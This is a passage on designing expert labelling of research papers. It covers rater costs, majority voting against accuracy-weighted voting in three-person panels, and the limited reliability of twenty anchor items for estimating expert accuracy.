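Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate and two hours per rating, the design would cost $252,000 and take each expert seven full-time weeks. Labelling the same 200 papers with one rater from each school would cost $120,000, so the extra ratings roughly double the cost. They also improve the labels in the common block, where a majority of three raters matches their school's key on 94% of papers, compared with 85% for a single rater.

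The study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers because such thorough reviews take days. At two working days per rating, the full design would cost about $2 million. A laboratory with less money could ask the experts to judge one central claim per paper, but that could leave out the part the schools disagree on.

Within a school of three, the laboratory should usually count votes equally. Suppose the experts' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 80%. If the laboratory knew these figures exactly, it would weight the votes 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39, and the best expert still couldn't outvote the other two. That expert's accuracy would have to exceed 94% before the weights changed any label. Twenty anchors can't measure such differences reliably. If all three experts have an accuracy of 85%, their highest and lowest scores will typically differ by nearly three correct answers by chance. Scores of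 19 and 16 out of 20 would give estimated accuracies of 95% and 80%, enough for the top scorer to outvote two experts who scored 16.

Chhan and colleagues' results also support simple voting in small expert panels, since their competence weights helped least when users had similar error rates. The weights are more useful in large crowds where some people are careful and others are close to guessing. On a small panel, the laboratory can still use the anchors and repeats to identify an expert whose ratings are nearly random, then ask that expert what went wrong before deciding whether to keep the votes.
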